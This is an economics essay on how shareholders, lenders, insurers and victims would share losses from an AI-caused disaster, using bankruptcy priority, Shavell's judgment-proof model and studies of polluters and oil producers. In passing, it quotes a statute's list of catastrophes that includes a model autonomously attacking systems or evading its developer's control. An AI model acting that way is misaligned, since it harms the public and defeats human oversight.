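# How Shareholders, Lenders and Insurers Price the Risk of an AI Catastrophe

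## Who loses what when an AI developer causes a disaster

AI developers train artificial-intelligence models and sell their use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet are among the largest. Training is expensive, so developers raise money by selling shares and borrowing. They also buy insurance against lawsuits. If one of their models helped to cause a disaster, shareholders, lenders and insurers would lose different amounts, determined by company law, bankruptcy law and the wording of insurance policies. The people harmed would bear any remaining losses.

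An AI catastrophe is a tail risk, meaning a rare event whose loss would be far larger than ordinary losses. How hard shareholders, lenders or insurers might press a developer for more safety depends largely on how much of that loss they would bear.

### Shares, loans and liability policies

Shareholders own whatever the company is worth after it has paid everyone it owes. They have no right to a fixed payment, but they gain when the company prospers. If it fails, they can lose what they invested and no more. Under this rule, called limited liability, a person who wins a lawsuit against the company can claim the company's assets but not the shareholders' own savings.

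A lender is promised interest on set dates and the principal back at the end. (A bond is a loan divided into tradeable slices.) Lenders gain nothing extra if the company doubles in value, and they lose nothing if it halves, as long as enough remains to repay them. Shareholders lose their money first, which is why debt earns a lower return, according to Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*.

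Some lenders take security, a right to seize and sell a particular asset if the borrower stops paying. In AI, that asset is often the chips that run the models. Stefan Hepp, in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* (2026), says such loans are like mortgages, except that faster chips replace the old ones every two or three years and nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. An unsecured lender has only the company's general promise to pay.

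In return for a premium, an insurer agrees to pay damages that an AI developer owes to third parties, up to a policy limit and except for classes of loss that the policy excludes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the policies a developer is likely to hold. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers faulty work, such as an AI agent putting a bug into a customer's code. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to physical property. Some cyber policies might also apply, though that is unusual. Trout works for an AI insurer, but these descriptions are standard.

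One disaster can lead to thousands of lawsuits, but they do not multiply the insurer's limit. In Trout's example, a technology company with a limit of $5m per claim suffers a data breach, and its customers file 50 separate suits. The insurer still pays at most $5m because all 50 stem from one event. An insurer therefore knows when it signs a policy the most it can lose to a single disaster.

### The order of payment

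When a company cannot pay everyone it owes, a court supervises the division of what it has. American law has two main procedures for this. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee sells the assets and distributes the money. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, warns in its *Investor Bulletin* that existing shares are likely to be worthless in either case. In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the creditors usually receive the new shares and so become the company's owners.

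The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) publishes the text of section 726 of the Code, which governs a Chapter 7 distribution. Leaving out some detail, and adding the secured lenders who come before it, the order runs:

1. Secured lenders, out of the assets pledged to them.
2. Claims to which Congress has given priority, such as employees' unpaid wages up to a low cap.
3. Ordinary unsecured claims, among them those of bondholders, suppliers and accident victims.
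4. Unsecured claims that the creditor filed late without a good excuse.
5. Fines and punitive damages, so far as they go beyond compensation for actual financial loss.
6. Interest for the period since the bankruptcy filing.
7. The company itself, which in practice means its shareholders.

Creditors of the same rank share pro rata, so each receives the same fraction of its claim. If there is enough to pay 60 cents on the dollar, a bondholder owed $1,000 gets $600 and an injured person with a $1m claim gets $600,000. Punitive damages rank lower. A jury could add billions to its award to punish a reckless developer, but victims would receive none of that addition until the bondholders had their principal back.

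Victims are in this queue because someone whom a company has wrongfully injured has a tort claim, a right to damages that does not depend on a contract. Until the company pays, it owes that person money just as it would owe a bank. According to Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), American law ranks tort claimants behind secured creditors and alongside general creditors, with whom they share what is left in proportion to what each is owed.

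Unlike a bank that lends to the developer, the victims of a disaster are involuntary creditors, who never agreed to lend it money. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, base their comparison of national laws partly on this difference. A sophisticated lender who sees a risk of ranking low can charge more interest, demand security or refuse the loan. Tort victims can do none of this, because they learn that they are creditors only when they are harmed. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez concede that customers may sometimes protect themselves by not buying from a dangerous firm, but they think this is uncommon, since accidents are hard to foresee and often harm people who have no dealings with the firm. That seems plainly right for an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on a hospital.

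Most countries treat tort claims as ordinary unsecured claims, though Spain gives them priority. The United States does not, but Casey and Gurrea-Martinez point out that its courts award far larger damages than courts elsewhere, which has a similar effect to priority. Unsecured creditors share the available pool in proportion to their claims, so a larger award brings a larger share.

### Three sizes of loss

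California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage to property. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, lists three types of incident that qualify: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly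 available, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

Legislators wrote this definition to decide which dangers a developer must assess, disclose and report. A large company could pay for a disaster that just meets the definition and still be far from running out of money. Sorting losses by whether anyone can pay them helps show who bears them.

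The company can pay some losses. Every victim who wins in court then gets the full award, with the insurer paying up to its limit and the shareholders bearing the rest. Anthropic has already had a loss of this size, a $1.5bn copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Sellers (2026) reports this in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, citing the prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. The settlement exceeds California's $1bn threshold, but it does not count as a catastrophe under the statute because copying books is not on the list of incidents.

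Larger losses bankrupt the company, at a point that varies from one developer to another. Creditors then divide what is left, and some of the harm goes uncompensated. Trout finds it extremely unlikely that a $20bn liability would exceed what Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could pay, given their net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout thinks it could very plausibly bankrupt many of the startups, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors. That judgment relies on valuations from the first half of 2025, and these companies change quickly. Insurance would do little to increase the loss a company could survive. Anthropic concedes that its policies may not give "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm" an AI incident could do (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

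Anthropic's prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). If humanity died out, or if the courts and banks that enforce claims stopped working, shares, bonds, insurance policies and damages awards would all be worthless. Trout regards existential risks as obviously uninsurable on commercial terms, but argues that work to prevent smaller catastrophes should also reduce existential risks to the extent that the two are correlated. It is uncertain how much this would help, because precautions that stop a model from assisting a poisoner may do little about a model that has escaped its developer's control.

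### The example company

Suppose an AI developer's assets and prospects are worth $500bn before subtracting its debts. It owes $100bn in unsecured debt, so its shares are worth $400bn. It also has $1bn of liability cover, which is generous compared with known figures. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks, and that another source put the figure significantly lower.

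Each year the company runs a 2% chance of causing $10bn of harm (event A), a 0.5% chance of causing $450bn (event B) and a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion (event C). At most one of these happens in a year. The figures are illustrative, not forecasts. All three losses are far above California's $1bn figure, and only event A leaves the company solvent. Event C is more than four times the roughly $1.1 trillion surplus that Trout gives for all American property and casualty insurers combined, but it is still a bankrupting loss, because the courts would be open and the creditors alive. The example leaves out extinction because it has no meaningful dollar value.

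The expected loss is $7.45bn a year, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability: 2% of $10bn ($0.20bn), 0.5% of $450bn ($2.25bn) and 0.1% of $5,000bn ($5.00bn). Tracing the payments in event B shows who bears the loss.

1. The victims have suffered $450bn of harm. The insurer pays its limit of $1bn, and they still have a claim of $449bn against the company.
2. Lenders have a claim of $100bn. Claims therefore total $549bn, against a company worth $500bn. Nothing remains for the shareholders, who lose their whole $400bn.
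3. Victims and lenders have the same rank, so each creditor recovers 500/549 of its claim, or about 91.07 cents on the dollar.
4. Lenders receive $91.07bn and lose $8.93bn.
5. Victims receive $408.93bn from the company. With the insurer's $1bn they have $409.93bn, and $40.07bn of their harm goes uncompensated.

The four losses, 400 + 8.93 + 1 + 40.07, add up to the original $450bn. The same procedure works for any loss. If the harm is $401bn or less, the insurer pays the first $1bn and the shareholders bear the rest. If the harm is a larger amount, L billion dollars, each creditor recovers 500 / (L − 1 + 100) of what it is owed. In event C, this is 500/5,099, or less than ten cents on the dollar.

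| Event ($bn) | Chance per year | Total harm | Shareholders lose | Lenders lose | Insurer loses | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5% | 450 | 400 | 8.93 | 1 | 40.07 |
| C | 0.1% | 5,000 | 400 | 90.19 | 1 | 4,508.81 |
| Expected loss per year | | 7.45 | 2.58 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 4.71 |

The bottom row shows the expected loss for each column, found by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results. For shareholders, this is 2% of 9, plus 0.5% of 400, plus 0.1% of 400, which comes to 2.58. "Victims lose" means harm that nobody compensates them for.

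Victims, who have no contract with the company and receive no return from it, bear 63% of the expected loss. Shareholders bear 35%, and lenders and the insurer together bear about 2%.

The groups also differ in which event accounts for most of their expected loss. More than three quarters of the insurer's expected loss comes from event A, the smallest and most likely, because a $10bn accident exhausts the policy just as a $5,000bn one does. Event B accounts for more than three quarters of the shareholders' expected loss. Event C accounts for two thirds of the lenders' and 96% of the victims'. Event C causes $4,550bn more harm than event B. The victims bear $4,469bn of that increase, the lenders bear $81bn, and the shareholders and the insurer bear nothing.

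The ranking changes when each group's expected loss is measured against the money it has at stake. The insurer's expected loss is small in dollars but equals 2.6% of its limit every year, before it adds anything for costs and capital. The expected loss is about 0.65% of the value of their shares for shareholders and about 0.13% of the debt for lenders.

The victims' rank among creditors has a fairly small effect on their expected loss. If the $100bn of debt were secured on assets that held their value, lenders would lose nothing in any of the three events, and the victims' expected loss would rise from $4.71bn to $4.84bn a year. If victims ranked ahead of the lenders, their expected loss would fall to $4.50bn and the lenders' would rise to about $0.35bn. The combined expected loss is $4.84bn a year under any of these rules. The ranking only changes how victims and lenders split it, because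 in event C the company is worth far less than it owes them.

The debt in the example resembles the senior unsecured bonds of the largest cloud-computing companies, which Hepp puts at about $520bn. Other AI debt is secured, or is owed by a company other than the developer. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company to raise $35bn, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's creditors, including victims of a disaster, would ordinarily have no claim on those chips, because Anthropic only rents them.

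The example simplifies in two larger ways. First, it assumes that courts always hold the company liable for all the harm it causes. In practice, victims would have to prove what caused their injuries, and Trout doubts that they could do so for many harms that arise from several AI systems interacting. If courts held the company liable only half the time, the expected losses of the shareholders, lenders and insurer would all halve, and the victims' expected losses would rise to about $6.08bn. Second, the example leaves out policy exclusions, which would shift a further, much smaller amount away from the insurer.

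The example also simplifies by assuming that the company is still worth $500bn immediately after the disaster. A developer that caused a catastrophe might lose its customers, staff and permission to operate. Trout notes that the startups' assets are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and brands, or are the skills of employees who can leave. Little of that would survive for creditors to sell. Suppose event B also halved the company's value, to $250bn. Shareholders would lose the same $400bn as before, but creditors would recover only 46 cents on the dollar. The lenders' loss would rise from $8.93bn to about $54bn, and the victims' from $40bn to about $245bn.

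## Limited liability and losses larger than the company

In the example, limited liability caps the shareholders' loss at $400bn, so event C costs them no more than event B. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how such a cap affects an injurer's willingness to prevent accidents, and economists still start from that model. Shavell calls an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages it owes, so even a company worth hundreds of billions can be judgment-proof against a large enough loss. Shavell gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

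### How the cap reduces care

Suppose a company spends x dollars a year on safety. The probability of an accident that year is p(x), and an accident would do L dollars of harm. Courts can take no more than V dollars from the company, so V is the most it could lose. Each additional dollar spent on safety lowers the probability of an accident, but by less than the one before.

The company and its potential victims together bear an expected yearly cost of

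x + p(x)L

This sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

1 + p′(x)L = 0, or −p′(x)L = 1

Here −p′(x) is how much one more dollar of spending lowers the probability of an accident, so −p′(x)L is the expected harm that the dollar prevents. The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. Shavell calls this the efficient level of care.

A company that considers only its own money minimises a different sum:

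x + p(x)min(L, V)

If V is at least as large as L, the two sums are identical and the company spends the efficient amount. If V is smaller, the company's condition becomes

−p′(x)V = 1

Suppose the company's value, V, is a tenth of the loss, L. At the efficient level of safety spending, the last dollar prevents a dollar of expected harm but saves the company only ten cents, because the victims would have borne the other ninety. The company therefore spends less, stopping where its last dollar saves it a dollar and prevents ten dollars of expected harm. A company with few enough assets spends nothing on safety.

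Shavell's own version also allows for an injurer who may dislike risk, and it treats care as effort rather than spending. When care costs money, there is a second effect in the opposite direction, which Trout credits to the economist T. Randolph Beard. If the accident bankrupts the company, creditors take whatever it has left, so the company would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. Each dollar of care therefore costs the company only 1 − p dollars on average. This discount could matter for a likely accident, but for event C, with its 0.1% chance, it is a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

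### What prevention is worth to the example company

It is worth paying up to the expected annual loss from an event each year to rule it out. For society, that loss includes all the harm, while for shareholders it includes only the part they bear.

| Event | Chance per year | Worth to society ($bn a year) | Worth to shareholders ($bn a year) | Shareholders' figure as a share of society's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
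| A | 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 90% |
| B | 0.5% | 2.25 | 2.00 | 89% |
| C | 0.1% | 5.00 | 0.40 | 8% |
| All three | | 7.45 | 2.58 | 35% |

Here V is the $400bn value of the shares. The two totals differ by $4.87bn a year, and event C accounts for 94% of the difference. Shareholders have nearly the right incentive for losses the company can pay, and almost all of the shortfall comes from harm that exceeds the value of their shares.

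Spending $1bn a year to rule out event C would be worth $5bn a year to society but would leave shareholders $600m a year worse off. Spending the same amount to rule out event B would cover its cost for both society and shareholders.

The cap also affects which risks a developer works on. Suppose it can spend $500m a year to halve the chance of either event B or event C. Halving the chance of event B is worth $1bn a year to shareholders and $1.1bn to society. Halving the chance of event C is worth $200m a year to shareholders and $2.5bn to society. Shareholders therefore prefer to spend the money on event B, so the size of a developer's safety budget is a poor guide to how well it guards against the worst outcomes.

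By this calculation, shareholders have even less reason to pay for precautions that limit the size of a disaster. If better containment cut the harm in event C from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, society would gain $2.5bn a year, but shareholders would gain nothing because they would lose $400bn in either case.

How much the company would spend depends on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that each $100m a year halves the remaining chance of event C. Shareholders would want the company to spend about $147m a year, which leaves a yearly chance of 0.036%. The efficient amount is about $512m, which leaves 0.0029%. The extra $365m would prevent about $1.7bn of expected harm a year. Without it, the remaining chance is 12.5 times the efficient level, which is the ratio of L to V. For event B, on the same assumption, the company would spend $379m when it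 should spend $396m.

Shavell also applies the argument to the decision to enter a dangerous business. An electric utility with $100m of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, because it stands to lose only the $100m. An AI developer faces a similar choice each time it decides whether to release a more capable model. Suppose a release would earn the example company $4bn a year and create the risk of all three events. Shareholders expect to lose $2.58bn a year from those events, so they favour the release. The expected harm is $7.45bn a year, so the release is a net loss to society unless users gain at least $3.45bn a year beyond what they pay.

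### Whether a court would make the developer pay

All these figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under the other main rule, negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell proves that the shortfall in care is smaller under negligence, because a company that meets the required standard escapes liability, whereas under strict liability extra care only makes an accident less likely.

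The halving assumption shows roughly how far a negligence rule helps. Suppose courts require the efficient level of care against each event. For event B, meeting the standard costs $396m a year, while falling short costs shareholders at least $524m in spending and expected losses combined, so the company complies. For event C, the standard costs $512m and ignoring it costs about $291m, so the company ignores it. On these assumptions, the company stops complying once the harm exceeds about 2.7 times what shareholders have at stake. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what adequate care would have been, which is hard when the technology is new and the developer understands it better than anyone else.

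A developer might also escape liability under either rule if victims cannot prove causation, or if a criminal misused the system to cause the harm. Trout reports a growing consensus among scholars, with many caveats, that developers can reduce AI losses more cheaply than users or operators can. That is a reason to make developers liable, but it does not establish how a court would rule.

If q is the probability that a court holds the company liable, the company minimises

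x + p(x) · q · min(L, V)

With q at one half, preventing each event is worth half as much to shareholders. Events A and B then account for about 22% of the gap between society's valuation and the shareholders', up from about 6%. So doubts about liability weaken the incentive to prevent even losses that the company could easily pay. Giving victims access to more money would not fix this. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) concedes that a proposal to make the whole industry pay when one firm cannot would have little effect if courts rarely find firms liable.

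### Whether the largest developers are judgment-proof

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, described AI developers as judgment-proof "to an extent" and recommended compulsory insurance partly for that reason. A year later, Trout examined the companies' finances and changed position, concluding, to Trout's own surprise, that other distortions matter more than judgment-proofness and that insurers could do more good elsewhere. At about the same time, Friedman listed judgment-proofness as one of three main causes of underinvestment in safety.

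Most of this disagreement is about the size of the loss. Trout tests the companies against a $20bn liability because that is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Friedman considers much larger disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company that can easily survive a $20bn liability may still have no hope of paying $16 trillion.

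Trout puts the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions. The shareholders of a company whose shares are worth $3 trillion would bear all of a Katrina-sized loss. Preventing event C would be worth $3bn a year to them, compared with $0.4bn to the shareholders of the example company and $5bn to society. The larger company's shareholders would bear less than a fifth of a $16 trillion loss. Friedman's claim that no single AI firm could pay therefore seems right for losses the size of a pandemic's but doubtful for those the size of a hurricane's.

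Growth does not necessarily solve the problem. If a developer's value rises because more hospitals, banks and power companies depend on its models, the harm it could do may rise too. The incentive depends on the ratio of the potential loss, L, to the developer's value, V.

Trout's finding also covers only how much insurers could improve matters, and $20bn of cover is small compared with what the largest developers already have at stake. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash at all times. That guess is consistent with Shavell's model, in which raising V from $400bn to $420bn increases the value to shareholders of preventing event C from $0.40bn to only $0.42bn a year. A developer can ignore an extra $20bn and still be badly judgment-proof against a $5 trillion loss.

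Companies that are not yet giants may be able to raise money from investors to pay a judgment, but only if the judgment is smaller than the value of the business. Investors might pay a $20bn judgment to rescue a business worth far more than that. If the judgment exceeded the value of the business, their money would go to the victims and they would get shares worth less than they had paid. Trout also considers xAI less judgment-proof than its peers, partly because Musk, the world's richest person, backs it. But limited liability protects rich shareholders too, so while Musk might choose to rescue the company, a court could not ordinarily make him do so.

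Limited liability also protects a parent company, which is a shareholder of its subsidiaries. Trout's comparison counts the assets of the whole group, but if one subsidiary were legally at fault for a catastrophe, victims might be able to reach only that subsidiary's assets. This would matter a great deal if the group had put its riskiest work into a small company, but little if the subsidiary held most of the group's business. Courts sometimes make parents pay. Easterbrook and Fischel argued in 1985 that courts have better reason to hold a parent liable than an individual investor, because many benefits of limited liability do not arise between a parent and its subsidiary.

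Trout objects more broadly that the model includes only the money a company has now, and leaves out future profits, privileges the company might lose in bankruptcy, and anything its leaders value besides money. Measuring V by market value answers the point about future profits, since a share price already includes expected profits. The point about leaders' values is harder to answer, because founders may care a good deal about not killing people and Shavell's equations do not capture that. The equations describe how much care a company would take out of financial self-interest alone, so any further care has to come from conscience, regulation or some other pressure.

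Some other pressures lead developers to take less care. Trout and Friedman both argue that developers are in a race, so spending money and computing power on safety may let a rival get ahead. Trout adds that a developer pays the full cost of its safety research while its competitors share the benefits. Neither problem depends on limited liability, and both would remain if every developer could pay for any harm it caused.

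### Collapse, reputation and rescue

A company may have lost much of its market value by the time a court awards damages. The American Superfund programme, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, has had this problem with companies that depend far less on their reputation than an AI developer does. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists claims by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of $4.8bn against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6bn against Asarco and $2.1bn against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of what it claimed.

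A collapse in the company's value is bad for victims, but the prospect of one can make shareholders more careful. Suppose event A, the $10bn accident, also drives away customers and brings new restrictions, so that the example company's shares lose a fifth of their value. Shareholders then lose $89bn instead of $9bn. Preventing event A is worth $1.78bn a year to them, almost nine times the expected harm the accident does to others, so they might even want to spend too much on preventing it.

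In event C, a ruined reputation costs shareholders nothing extra because they lose everything anyway. Fear of a collapsing share price can therefore give a company a strong reason to prevent disasters it would survive, but almost no additional reason to prevent those that would destroy it.

Part of the damage to reputation also falls on competitors, as in Trout's example of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, and Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. An AI disaster could hurt every developer in much the same way, but a developer has no financial reason to count its rivals' losses when deciding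 how much to spend on safety.

Governments may also step in. Trout gives two conditions under which an expected rescue would weaken incentives: the disaster must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the industry must look too important to lose. Trout thinks the first condition already holds and the second increasingly does. Besides a bailout, the help could be emergency services, relief for victims, cheap loans or government contracts, all of which spare the company costs it would otherwise bear.

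The effect on shareholders depends on whom the government rescues. If they expected a 25% chance that a rescue would leave their shares intact, preventing event B would be worth $1.5bn a year to them instead of $2bn, and preventing event C $0.3bn instead of $0.4bn. If the government saved the company but wiped out its shareholders, their incentive would stay the same and only the creditors would benefit.

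A rescue is far from certain. Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that the companies responsible received little charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services and funds. A disaster might equally well lead to a regulatory backlash, and that possibility gives developers less reason to count on help.

### Evidence from polluters, oil producers and bankers

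Nobody has observed how a company behaves when it faces a possible $5 trillion liability. Economists have instead studied legal changes that altered how much of a smaller loss a company or its managers would bear.

Akey and Appel studied parent companies and pollution in a 2021 *Journal of Finance* paper. Before 1998, American appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Some courts made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others did so only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and left parents liable only for such abuse or if they had run the polluting site themselves. The ruling gave the parents of about half the plants in the study a protection that the other parents already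 had.

The data come from annual reports to the EPA between 1994 and 2003 and cover plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. The study compares each plant with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in parts of the country where the law had hardly changed. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors apparently valued the protection, since shares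 in the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the oral arguments in the case.

This is good evidence that limited liability reduces care, and it comes from established companies with professional managers. The effect was particularly strong where the parent was publicly traded. Its size does not carry over to AI, though, because industrial waste is routine and measurable, and the average Superfund clean-up costs $43m. Plants report their own emissions, and other environmental rules stayed in force throughout, which probably limited the response. The result is most relevant to AI groups that put risky work into a subsidiary. It suggests they would take somewhat less care if the parent were safe from claims, particularly if the subsidiary had little money of its own.

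Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a change that made small companies bear more of the harm they caused. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to have a surety bond, which is a promise, usually from an insurer, to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer goes out of business and leaves pollution behind. An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, describes many producers as having too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Most of the roughly 5,300 producers had revenues below $1m a year. The smallest firms, which together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas, were responsible for almost all the wells abandoned without being plugged. In 2001 and 2002 Texas failed to collect 68% of the penalties it imposed for breaking oil and gas rules, most often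 because the company had closed and had no assets.

Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence. The renewal date depended on when the firm had first applied, so some firms had to buy bonds months before others for reasons unrelated to safety. Boomhower could therefore separate the effect of the rule from that of oil prices and other changes. A low-risk firm with five wells might pay $330 a year for its bond, while a firm with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay $2,475 and also have to put up collateral.

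About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, about 65% more than usual. The rule raised the exit rate by about 12 percentage points among the smallest two-fifths of firms and had no effect on it among the largest fifth. The smallest 80% of firms that stayed in business cut their oil production by about 4% on average. Well blowouts, unplugged wells and violations of water-protection rules all fell sharply. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the published article, water violations fell only among small producers. The drop came partly from better practices and partly from the departure of the firms with the worst records.

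The Texas results match Shavell's account of how companies decide how much care to take and whether to be in the business at all. They are most relevant to small AI companies that adapt or run powerful models and have few assets to lose. Large developers look more like the biggest fifth of Texas producers, whose behaviour did not change, but the comparison holds only for losses the developers could pay. The bonds were also tiny compared with the losses an AI catastrophe could cause, since a $25,000 bond covered up to ten wells. Insurers could judge a Texas producer by its past record, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

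A company may also pass a liability to someone less able to pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas producers often transfer low-revenue wells to firms with less revenue than their own. Transferred wells keep producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An AI developer might likewise leave a dangerous application to a small business customer. This would protect the developer less than transferring a well protects an oil producer, because victims could still try to sue the developer for building the model.

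Bestfoods and the Texas rule changed what companies had to lose, while *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines what managers had to lose personally. It studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws put a wife's wealth beyond the reach of her husband's creditors. The laws protected only couples who married after they took effect, so two equally rich bankers could have different amounts at risk depending on when they married. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The difference was greatest when the wife was relatively wealthy, which supports the idea that liability was the cause.

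These banks mostly put their own investors and depositors at risk, who had chosen to deal with them. The study is therefore weaker evidence about harm to strangers, but it does suggest that people run a company more cautiously when their own fortunes depend on the outcome. A founder whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI developer would lose a great deal in any disaster that bankrupted the company, but would lose no more if the disaster were larger.

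## When shareholders gain from risk

Limited liability reduces shareholders' losses from a disaster, but debt can give them a reason to welcome risk. According to an argument from corporate finance, once a company has borrowed, its shareholders can profit from a gamble even if it lowers the value of the company as a whole. An AI developer faces roughly this choice when it can either test a new model slowly or rush it out ahead of a rival.

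### Shares as a call option

A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on a set date. If the asset is then worth more than that price, the holder can buy it and keep the difference. Otherwise the holder lets the option expire and loses only what it cost. Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, treated shares in an indebted company as a call option on the company's assets. When the debt falls due, shareholders can in effect buy the assets by repaying the lenders. If the assets are worth less than the debt, limited liability lets the shareholders default without owing the shortfall, and the lenders take the assets.

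In the simplest version, the company pays no dividends and has a single debt of D, due in T years. Its assets are worth W today and will be worth W_T when the debt falls due. On that date the two groups receive:

Shareholders: max(W_T − D, 0)

Lenders: min(W_T, D)

Today's value of the shares, S, is then

S = W·N(d₁) − D·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where

d₁ = [ln(W/D) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

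Here r is the interest rate on a safe loan, and σ is volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the assets' value. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, ln is the natural logarithm, and e^(−rT) converts a payment due in T years into today's money. N(d₂) is roughly the chance that the company will be able to repay.

The table shows what happens to the example company's shares if volatility doubles from 40% to 80% a year while its assets stay worth $500bn. In this example, the debt falls due in five years and, for simplicity, r is zero.

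| Debt ($bn) | Shares at 40% volatility ($bn) | Shares at 80% volatility ($bn) | Gain to shareholders ($bn) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480 | 482 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 403 | 432 | 29 | 7 |
| 400 | 210 | 335 | 125 | 59 |

Lenders lose exactly what shareholders gain. With $400bn of debt, the lenders' claim falls in value from $290bn to $165bn. If the debt is only $20bn, shareholders can gain very little at the lenders' expense.

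Shareholders gain from risk when their payoff is convex, meaning they gain more from a good outcome than they lose from an equally bad one. If a company owes $100bn and its assets are worth $120bn, a $50bn rise in the assets adds $50bn to the value of the shares, but a $50bn fall costs shareholders only $20bn. They have this advantage only when lenders would not be fully repaid in the bad outcome. If the assets were worth $500bn, a $50bn swing in either direction would move the value of the shares by the full $50bn, and shareholders would gain nothing from the risk.

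Merton's formula assumes that the assets' value moves up and down in many small steps, but a catastrophe is a single enormous fall. The formula therefore helps explain why shareholders might like a volatile business, but it prices rare disasters poorly.

### A choice between care and speed

Jensen and Meckling (1976) concluded in *Theory of the Firm* that an owner who borrows for a safe project has a reason to switch to a riskier one afterwards, because the owner keeps the gains and the lenders share the losses. Lenders have worried since then about this problem, which economists call risk-shifting.

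Suppose the example company, which owes $100bn, is deciding how to develop its next model. If it proceeds carefully, it will be worth $500bn. If it races, it has an even chance of being worth $920bn or nothing.

| Value ($bn) | Careful | Race succeeds | Race fails | Race, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 500 | 920 | 0 | 460 |
| Shareholders | 400 | 820 | 0 | 410 |
| Lenders | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

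Racing lowers the company's expected value by $40bn. Shareholders still gain $10bn, because lenders lose $50bn.

Without debt, the shareholders would own the whole company. They would compare $500bn with $460bn and refuse to race. In general, shareholders of a company with debt D (in $bn) prefer to race if

½(920 − D) > 500 − D

which is true when D is more than 80. The odds matter too. With $100bn of debt, shareholders want to race if the chance of success is above 48.8%, while racing increases the value of the whole company only if the chance is above 54.3%. So debt of this size changes the decision only within a fairly narrow band of odds. With $400bn of debt the band is much wider, because shareholders would race at anything above 19.2%.

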